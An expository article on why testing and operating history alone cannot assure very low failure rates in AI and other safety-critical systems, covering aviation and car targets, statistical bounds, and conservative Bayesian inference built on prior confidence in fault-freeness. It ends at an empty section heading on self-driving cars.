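# Why testing and past operation alone cannot assure AI systems, and how the dependability and trustworthiness views respond

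## What assurance asks for and how rare failures must be

Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that a system's harmful failures will stay below a stated rate. Engineers developed it for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and other machines whose failures can kill people, and they are now trying to work out how far it extends to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Making a system more reliable is not enough to assure it, because a team can improve a system a great deal and still have no good grounds for saying how often it will fail. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) welcome the improvements from much recent work on AI but object that improvement alone does not establish a bound on failures.

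Bloomfield and Rushby write that the first reaction of press and public to a major failure is "they didn't test it enough." Whether that complaint is fair depends on how rare failures must be. If a ticket machine may misprint one ticket in a thousand, its maker can print several thousand tickets, count the bad ones and have a decent estimate of the failure rate by the end of the week. This doesn't work for a flight control system that may fail only once in a billion hours, because no feasible amount of testing lasts long enough to reveal such a rare event. Risk is usually defined as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so for a harm of fixed severity, risk depends only on frequency.

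### Faults, failures and demands

In 2004, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues published *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, with definitions they hoped specialists in different fields could share. The effort had begun in 1980. A braking system can illustrate how the main terms relate to each other.

A car's computer might read how hard the driver presses the brake pedal and send the brakes a matching command. If a programmer has stored the pedal reading in a slot of memory too small for the largest values, a very hard press wraps round to a small number, much as an old odometer rolls over to zero. This defect in the system is a fault. It can have no effect for years while drivers brake gently, and Avizienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. When a driver stamps on the pedal, the memory holds a wrong number, and this incorrect internal state is an error.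 The error may do no harm, since the computer might compare the reading with a second sensor and discard it. If the wrong number reaches the brakes, the car barely slows, and this departure from required behaviour is a failure.

The sequence can repeat at a larger scale. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which the failure of one part causes a fault in whatever contains it. To the engineer responsible for the whole car, the failed brake computer is a fault, which may or may not lead to a crash.

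Each press of the brake pedal is a demand, an occasion when the system must act correctly, and the failure probability is the chance of failure per demand. If one press in 100,000 is hard enough to trigger the fault, and nothing catches the error, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers give a rate per hour or per mile instead. A driver who brakes a hundred times an hour would meet this failure about once in a thousand hours. The same brakes therefore fail at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻³ per hour, so figures for two systems can be compared only when they use the same units.

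The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in real use. Suppose a taxi firm in the mountains buys the car, and its drivers stamp on the pedal once in every thousand presses. The failure probability rises a hundredfold even though the code is unchanged. Failure probability depends on both the system and how it is used, so Avizienis and colleagues want test inputs to represent the operational profile when engineers use tests to measure reliability.

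An assurance case is an organised set of claims, evidence and argument supporting one overall claim about a system; a safety case is an assurance case about safety. For the brakes, the top claim might be that they respond wrongly to no more than one press in ten million. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the memory slot holds every value the sensor can produce and that the second sensor catches bad readings. The evidence would be analysis of the code and measurements on a test bench, and the argument would explain why the narrower claims, if true, are enough to establish the top one. A reviewer who checked the claim about the memory slot would find the fault in minutes, without anyone pressing the pedal.

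Sometimes a system fails even though every component does what its designers required, because the requirements themselves are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The problems arose earlier, in deciding what the system should do and which hazards it must deal with. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a typical case, where the engineering process did not deal with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor.

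### The aircraft target

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical target. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, defines this as a failure so unlikely that it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type.

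Bloomfield and Rushby turn these words into a number. All the airplanes of a modern type make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, and an average flight lasts about 90 minutes. That comes to between 1.5 × 10⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁹ flight hours. For a failure not to occur in that time, its rate must be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours.

If failures occur at random at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number over the life of the type is 0.15 at the low end of the range and 1.5 at the high end. The chance of at least one failure is then roughly 14% at the low end and 78% at the high end, so for the most heavily flown types the numerical limit is less strict than the verbal requirement.

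According to the FAA, the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour originated with British regulators preparing to certify Concorde in the 1960s. They took the probability of a severe accident to be about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such accidents together. Analysing every hazard to add up the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred system-related catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

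The limit thus applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. On the flight numbers above, a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would produce between 15 and 150 catastrophes over the life of the type. No regulator would accept that. The FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals. The limits are looser for lesser harms, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per hour for failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people and 10⁻⁵ for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

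In aviation, the FAA still considers exhaustive tests potentially appropriate for simple equipment. For complex or highly integrated systems, it says they may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests to run. Manufacturers may then use what the agency calls development assurance. They define the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage.

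### Cars, and a scale for everything else

With cars it is less clear what the target should be. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, by Bloomfield and Rushby's figure. Official statistics are close to it: NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or 11 per billion. (The agency's figure counts deaths, and one accident can cause several.)

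A self-driving car ought to be safer than that, so one might ask for no more than one death per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this, at an average of 30 miles per hour, to "around 10⁻⁷ per hour", but the conversion gives 30 × 10⁻⁹, or 3 × 10⁻⁸, per hour. Their rate is about three times too high, which makes the target look easier to meet than it is.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept driverless cars that were only ten times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said a tenfold improvement was nowhere near good enough. Germany has some 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought even 320 due to driverless cars would be a disaster. They also mention the robotaxi company Cruise, which lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked under its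 wheels, though they allow that the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the loss. If the public wants driverless cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that cars would then need to be at least as safe as aircraft.

The conclusion seems broadly right, but the comparison is rough. The car figure counts deaths from every cause, whereas 10⁻⁹ covers a single failure condition in an aircraft. Even the tenfold target for cars is stricter per hour than the older aircraft allowance of 10⁻⁷ for all system-related catastrophes together. But an air crash usually kills far more people than a car crash.

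Bloomfield and Rushby use a four-step scale for systems in general. Weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance 10⁻⁶, strong assurance 10⁻⁹ and exceptional assurance 10⁻¹². They put fatal accidents in airplanes and cars under strong assurance. They suggest that one should perhaps demand exceptional assurance where people speak of a risk to human existence from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match or surpass people across a wide range of activities).

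Bloomfield and Rushby call all these allocations speculative. The right level depends on how many copies of a system are running, how people use them and what a failure does. An AI service that answers a hundred million requests a day with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per request would fail about a hundred times a day. That rate is acceptable if the failures are clumsy sentences but not if they are fatal mistakes in drug doses, even though one failure per million requests sounds excellent. They conclude that the risks of AI applications need further analysis before anyone can place them on the scale.

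### Why a neural network is opaque

A reviewer could find the fault in the brake computer by reading the program. This is possible because a person wrote each line of ordinary code for a particular purpose, which another person can trace. Often the reviewer can settle a question for every possible input at once, such as whether the memory slot can hold the largest pedal reading. Traditional assurance relies heavily on this kind of knowledge.

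A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on numbers called weights, of which a large network has billions. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing each one. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts each weight slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this a very large number of times. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes machine-learning systems as deriving their algorithms from data rather than from explicit human instructions.

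Opacity in this sense means that engineers cannot currently use a network's weights to predict in detail how it will treat an input nobody has tried, without running the network. This is true even when they have full access and can print every weight and follow every multiplication.

Suppose the car also has a camera and a trained network that triggers the brakes when a pedestrian steps out, and the network misses a man pushing a bicycle at dusk. The fault behind this failure is hard to locate, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The training examples may have included too few people with bicycles, or too few at dusk, leaving a defect spread across thousands of weights. The developers can train the network further on such pictures, but this changes many weights together and may disturb its behaviour in other situations. There is also no complete written description of what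 pedestrians look like against which to verify the result.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI makes two steps of the traditional assurance process difficult: specifying how the system works, and verifying that the specification and its implementation satisfy the safety requirements. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build into many different products, add a further problem because their makers do not know where others will use them and so can hardly analyse the hazards of those settings.

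### Two views, and a trap in their names

There are broadly two ways to respond. On the dependability view, assurance should rest only on parts that people thoroughly understand. Engineers therefore place little or no confidence in the learned component and surround it with guards, which are separate components that check its behaviour during operation and step in when it breaks a safety condition. On the trustworthiness view, careful training, analysis and testing can justify confidence in the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby argue mainly for the dependability view, and they criticise work on the other side for often failing to assess realistically the possible harms and the confidence needed. They still see merit in both views, and in practice a spectrum between them, with assurance cases differing in how much confidence they place in the learned component.

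The terms are easy to confuse because dependability engineers have long used "trustworthiness" as a synonym for dependability, and Bloomfield and Rushby gave it the contrasting sense used here. Avizienis and colleagues repeat the original definition of dependability, the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". They also compared dependability with trustworthiness and found the two essentially equivalent in their goals. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces the phrase "trustworthy AI" to "trustworthy computing". A white paper had named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as the pillars of trustworthy computing, and with AI the list grew to include properties such as accuracy on data that is new to the system.

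In a footnote explaining their terms, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI researchers tend to say "safety" for the property they want and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it. In the engineering of critical systems, "safety" has a narrower meaning and refers to the harm a system may do to its surroundings. They also find "trustworthy" a somewhat anthropomorphic word for a machine. So they kept "dependability" for their own position and used "trustworthiness" for the alternative. Because critics of the trustworthiness view chose its name, an author who writes elsewhere about "trustworthy AI" may have no objection to guards.

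## What failure-free testing can show by itself

Suppose a test team has not read the brake computer's program and has no record of similar products. They know only how it behaves on a test bench, where they press the pedal many times and the brakes respond correctly every time. They can use statistics to calculate how low a failure probability these results support.

### The classical bound

If each press fails with the same probability p, and the result of one press doesn't affect the next, then one press passes with probability 1 − p and n in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a run of 100 good presses has a probability of about 90%, so the team learns very little from seeing one. A run of 3,000 good presses has a probability of only about 5%, so seeing one gives the team some reason to think that p is lower than one in a thousand.

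Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the general formula n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is −2.996 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n failure-free demands support the claim that p is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives this "rule of three" and works the same example, in which establishing a limit of 0.001 takes 3,000 trials with no events.

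If equipment runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 0.05 when t is about 3/λ. This per-hour version agrees with the per-demand version when demands come at a steady pace. A system that handles K demands an hour, and fails on each with probability p, survives t hours with probability (1 − p)^(Kt), which is almost exactly e^(−Kpt).

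| Claimed limit | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Time at 100 demands an hour | Time if the limit is per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours | about 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years | about 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years | about 340,000 years |

To support a claim that the brakes respond wrongly to no more than one press in ten million, testers would need 30 million presses without a failure, which would take 34 years on one bench at a hundred presses an hour.

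*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the classical meaning of the 95%: if the failure rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of a failure-free run this long. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the brakes meet the limit. The rule is also hard on the manufacturer. Brakes with a failure rate exactly at the limit have only a 5% chance of passing the test, and a 90% chance of passing requires a failure rate about 28 times lower.

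### The 50-50 rule

The team might prefer to ask how likely the brakes are to get through the next year without a failure. Answering this requires Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate (the prior) and revises it using the results. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out the answer for an observer who starts in a kind of ignorance, with equal belief in every rate from zero upwards.

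After t hours without a failure, belief in each failure rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt), the chance that a system with that rate would run for t hours without failing. Scaled to total one, the belief is t·e^(−λt). At a given rate, the chance of s more hours without a failure is e^(−λs). The overall chance is the integral of the product, t·e^(−λ(t+s)), over all rates, which equals t/(t + s).

If s equals t, this probability is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. The chance is 91% for another 100 hours and only 9% for another 10,000.

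Bloomfield and Rushby build their case against testing alone on this rule. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they require about 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. That is around 115,000 years of continuous operation, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than 100 years. Even then, the chance of getting through the next 10⁹ hours without a failure would be no better than even. The classical calculation requires three times as much testing because it aims for 95% confidence. By that calculation, 10⁹ failure-free hours give only 63% confidence that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

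Littlewood and Strigini called this prior "rather unrealistic". It treats every failure rate as equally likely, so the range from 0 to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour gets as much weight as an equally narrow range around one failure per hour, and nearly all the initial belief goes to systems that fail constantly. No engineer believes this of a finished brake computer. Littlewood and Strigini therefore tried more sensible priors, asking what an observer must believe beforehand to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave it a 46% chance before the test, and the thousand hours raised this to 50%, so almost all the confidence came from sources other than the test. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to use such outside confidence carefully.

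Classical and Bayesian statistics give almost the same result here when the Bayesian calculation uses a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileage required for self-driving cars both ways, with a uniform prior on the chance of a fatality per mile, and the results differed by one mile.

### Why debugging and extra versions did not help

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper. They began with the standard life test, in which a team runs several copies of a system until a set number have failed. They wanted a test that would rarely reject a good system, with a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, and rarely accept one ten times worse. Such a test would have to run until three copies failed, which would take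 an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies on test.

Engineers can shorten the testing of a physical structure by overloading it. If a bridge holds far more than it will ever carry, they can trust it under ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explained why this doesn't work for software. A program fails on a particular combination of events, which may be quite undemanding, so there is usually no equivalent of a heavier load to test it with.

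Both papers then considered reliability-growth models, which are used when a team repeatedly runs a program until it fails and repairs the fault. The time between failures tends to lengthen, and the model extrapolates this trend to estimate the program's current reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought such models could be accurate for modest reliability targets. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from about 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. This was less than a fourfold gain, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Such diminishing returns are expected because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution.

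Butler and Finelli made the same point by extrapolating data from six experimental programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that if this trend continued perfectly, at ten inputs a second, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

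The models also tend to assume that repairs work. But a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The rule of three again limits how much reliability such a run can demonstrate.

Another hoped-for solution was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹², so at one input a second the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours. In theory, ordinary testing of each version would then be enough to establish a system failure rate too low to test directly.

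The result then depends on whether the versions fail independently. Some inputs are hard for every version, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But they fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

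In the best-known experiment on whether versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs in 1986. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicted, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% level. Butler and Finelli pointed out that such experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs but can't confirm it in very reliable ones. If versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a team could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that voting among versions is more reliable than using a single version. However, it is hard to know how large the increase is for a particular system.

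A good record with earlier products does not assure that the next one will succeed either. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded n times out of n, with nothing else known about it. The chance that it succeeds next time is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.

Software may be extremely reliable even when testing cannot demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argued that nobody could have justified such confidence before the switches had been used very extensively. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software, and cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under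 which an assessor could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, supporting even that figure takes 30,000 failure-free demands. The international safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard states that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

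### How many miles a car must drive

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They took the American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated how far autonomous cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. The rule of three gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

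At that time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode with no deaths. By the same rule, that record ruled out only fatality rates more than about 200 times the human rate.

Testing for less severe events takes far less driving because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. But a real fleet will have some crashes, so they also calculated the mileage needed to measure a failure rate or compare it with the human one. Estimating a fatality rate near the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths.

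Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing that they are safer at all, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. If the cars are only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars. The required mileage depends on the inverse square of the difference between the cars' rate and the human rate, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the mileage.

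In 11 billion miles of driving, human drivers would kill about 124 people, and self-driving cars that are 20% safer would kill about 99. Nobody could complete such a demonstration before release, because driving that many miles would in effect mean releasing the cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the improvement figures for relying on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated from the binomial distribution. It is also weak for the 5 billion, because a fleet driving that far would have about 43 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a fair approximation. A car far safer than a human driver would need much less driving to show that it is at least as safe as one. If its fatality rate were a hundredth of the human rate, it would have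 a 97% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death.

### What happens when a test fails

A team that sees a failure may still be able to support its claim by testing for longer. Let m = np be the number of failures expected in n demands at the claimed rate p. With no failures, the team sets e^(−m) equal to 0.05 and gets m = 3.0, as before. With one failure, it must include the chance of either zero or one failure, so the equation becomes e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, and m rises to 4.7. With two failures, the team adds m²/2 inside the brackets, and m rises to 6.3. To claim 10⁻³, the team therefore needs about 3,000 demands with no failures, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two.

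Two failures in a system that nobody changes only about double the number of tests needed, so Bloomfield and Rushby exaggerate when they write that the number becomes "astronomical" once there are failures. The word is more accurate for a system only slightly better than the claimed limit, because failures then keep arriving almost as fast as the claim allows. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a system 20% better than the limit needs about 54/p demands for an even chance of proving the claim, and one 10% better needs about 244/p. If the system is no better than the limit, more testing cannot properly establish the claim.

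After a serious failure, the team usually repairs the fault, which produces a different system. Zhao and colleagues observe that redesigning a car after a fatal crash could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. A cautious assessor would start again from zero and collect another 3/p failure-free demands after every repair.

The smaller multipliers also hold only if the team fixes the length of the test in advance. Suppose the team plans for 3,000 demands, sees one failure and carries on to 4,700. A system that fails at exactly one in a thousand now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

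### What makes a test count

All these numbers assume valid testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider very demanding even at 10⁻³. The team must draw its tests at random from an accurate operational profile, not just use the system "randomly". For example, brakes might fail only when the driver stamps on the pedal. If drivers do this once in 100,000 presses but the test bench does so once in a million, the team will test the dangerous case a tenth as often as it should, and the limit it calculates will be ten times too low.

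Repeating a test does not always add evidence. A team might drive a self-driving car on 30 routes, a hundred times each, and report 3,000 trips without failure. If the car's success depends only on the route, the team has run only 30 independent trials, which support a failure probability below about 10%, rather than below 0.1%.

The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, including whatever else is connected to the system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. They also reported that teams had done representative testing in realistic industrial conditions, and that later operation had confirmed the teams' predictions. The requirement is demanding, but teams can sometimes meet it for modest reliability targets.

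A person or program must also judge correctly whether each test passed. A sensor can do this for the brakes by comparing the braking force with the pedal pressure, but judging a medical summary may take a doctor's knowledge. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the team needs twice as many clean results to support the same claim. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, clean results give no evidence about that kind, however long the test goes on.

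### Simulation and parallel testing

A test of 10⁹ hours would take about 115,000 years on one computer, but a million copies running in parallel would finish it in about six weeks. A driving program can also run in a simulated city without endangering anybody. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that should supplement road tests, though they expect uncertainty to remain.

Running copies in parallel is a valid way to accumulate test hours as long as a system's chance of failure does not depend on how long it has been running. For example, a counter that overflows after 500 hours will not cause a failure in a million copies that each run for 100 hours.

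Butler and Finelli found that faster testing could work for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second and the target failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, one that receives an input a day would need 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually need longer to compute each answer, and checking the answers also takes time.

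Their doubts were about computing time, which enough machines can supply. But the simulator must also be faithful. Let δ be the share of real demands that it leaves out or gets wrong, such as a reflection in a wet road that is missing from the simulated camera image. The system might fail on every one of these, so however many hours it runs in simulation without failing, the team cannot claim a real failure probability below δ on that evidence alone. To show by sampling that δ is below 10⁻⁹, the team would have to compare about three billion real demands with their simulated counterparts and find no mismatch, which is as infeasible as testing the car directly.

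This worst case may be too harsh, because a system can cope with many situations that its simulator gets wrong. If the team had good grounds to believe that the system fails in at most one in a thousand of those situations, δ could be as high as 10⁻⁶, and three million comparisons would be enough. Those grounds would have to come from tests outside the simulator or from knowledge of how the system works. Physics can also help to justify the simulator, since the equations for a braking car are far better established than any statistical sample of braking cars. Part of the confidence then comes from understanding rather than from the number of tests.

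Testing a program that only answers written requests doesn't require simulating roads or weather. But testers still need requests like those real users send, and a way to judge billions of answers without missing the rare harmful one.

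## How prior confidence in a system changes the calculation

Suppose the test team now reads the brake computer's program and finds that the memory slot can hold every value the sensor can produce, that the code does what its specification requires, and that nothing else in the code could make the brakes ignore the pedal. If the team is right, the brakes will respond correctly however many times the pedal is pressed. No test can show this, because after n presses without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3/n.

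Such a program is fault-free, or "perfect". In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Perfection concerns design faults, so a hardware failure such as a burst tyre does not count against it. Nobody can be certain that a program is fault-free, since a reviewer may have overlooked a faulty line or the specification may be wrong. But the team can assign a probability q to the program being fault-free, and the chance that it never fails is then at least q, however long it runs.

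Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime and whose owner wants to be 90% sure that it will handle them all. The owner could show that its failure probability per demand is no higher than 10⁻⁵, which by the rule of three takes 300,000 failure-free tests. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free gives the same assurance without any tests. That probability also applies to any new use in which the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. For example, if the memory slot had been large enough for every reading, the brakes would have worked as well for the taxi drivers in the mountains as for anyone else.

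### Where the confidence comes from

In conventional engineering, the work starts with hazard analysis. In HAZOP, a common method, engineers ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. They turn the answers into requirements for the effects the system must have in the world, then into a specification of how its parts will behave.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work of checking the result into three tasks. Reviewers must show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program satisfies the specification, and that anything else in the program does no harm. If a programmer installs a whole library to get two trigonometric functions, for example, the reviewers must show that the other functions cannot interfere with the brakes. They can do this by reading the code or by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. Records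 of the development process add evidence by showing who reviewed what, which faults the reviewers found and whether anyone repaired them.

Safety standards have long required such evidence, but Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for how assessors use it. A standard may prescribe precautions for software that must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and assessors then treat software built with those precautions as meeting that limit. Even a count of the remaining faults would not give a failure rate, because one fault may cause a failure every day and another once in a century. The precautions are meant to avoid faults altogether, so they can directly support only the belief that the software has none.

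Regulators ask for different kinds of evidence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence of good production together with independent measures that include statistical testing, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Western civil aviation regulators accept development assurance for design faults without any probabilistic argument.

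### The worst case

Suppose the team is 95% sure that the brakes are fault-free, and then runs them for t hours without a failure. The chance of another s hours without failure depends on how often the team thinks the brakes would fail if they did have a fault, which could be anywhere from every minute to once in a million years. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a degree of belief for every rate in that range, and Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply it. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates.

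Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this step. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Infinitely many priors agree with those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

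If the assessor states only q, Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief, 1 − q, on a single failure rate r. The chance of s more hours without failure is then

[q + (1 − q)e^(−r(t+s))] / [q + (1 − q)e^(−rt)]

The numerator is the chance of passing all t + s hours, and the denominator is the chance of passing the first t hours. The assessor must find the r that makes the ratio smallest, which is neither very high nor very low. If r is very high, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed the test, so a system that passed is almost certainly fault-free. If r is very low, even a faulty system will probably get through the next s hours.

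When s equals t, the minimum can be found exactly. Writing x for e^(−rt), the ratio becomes [q + (1 − q)x²] / [q + (1 − q)x]. Setting its derivative to zero gives x = √q/(1 + √q), and the smallest value of the ratio is 2√q/(1 + √q). For q = 0.95, this is 98.7%. The worst rate is about 0.71/t, at which a faulty system has a 49% chance of passing the test and the same chance of getting through the next t hours. For longer predictions, the minimum has to be calculated numerically.

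| Prior probability of being fault-free (q) | Chance of another t hours without failure, at worst | Another 10t | Another 100t | Any length of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bound | no bound | no bound | no bound |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 95% |

With q = 0, the worst prior puts all belief on one very high failure rate. Passing the test can't change that belief, because the prior gives every other rate zero probability. The 50-50 rule avoids this problem only by assuming a uniform prior.

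A prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. Strigini and Povyakalo considered an assessor who gives a system a 50% chance of being fault-free and otherwise treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, a faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average. It would almost certainly fail early in a test, so a short run without failure nearly rules it out. After 1,000 demands without failure, this prior gives a 99.95% chance of another 1,000, while the worst case for the same 50% chance of being fault-free gives 82.8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that every failure probability is equally likely, which the assessor had no evidence for.

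### What the tenfold claim amounts to

Bloomfield and Rushby write that someone who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failure, can expect another 10n hours without failure. In the table, the chance of this is at least 96.4%, compared with only 9% under the 50-50 rule, so prior confidence makes a large difference.

However, the team could already claim 95% before testing began, and the n hours of testing raised the guaranteed figure by 1.4 percentage points. The factor of ten is also arbitrary, since the same prior gives at least 95.3% for another 100n hours and at least 95% for any length of time.

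Tests add more confidence to shorter predictions. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs to end up 95% confident of no mishap. The assessor must start at 93% to predict ten times as much operation as in the past, 82% to predict an equal amount, 50% for a fifth as much, and only 7% for one twenty-fifth as much. They conclude that confidence in a future much longer than the observed past must come mostly from what the assessor believed beforehand.

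Strigini and Povyakalo apply the method to the requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the life of an aircraft type. Being 90% confident that the software has no catastrophic fault is enough to meet the requirement as worded. But there would still be a 10% chance of a fault, which could be one that destroys one flight in a hundred, and they think people would find this unacceptable. So the manufacturer also needs evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it did have a fault. This evidence can fall far short of demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided it covers the early life of the aircraft.

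### Prior confidence in self-driving cars

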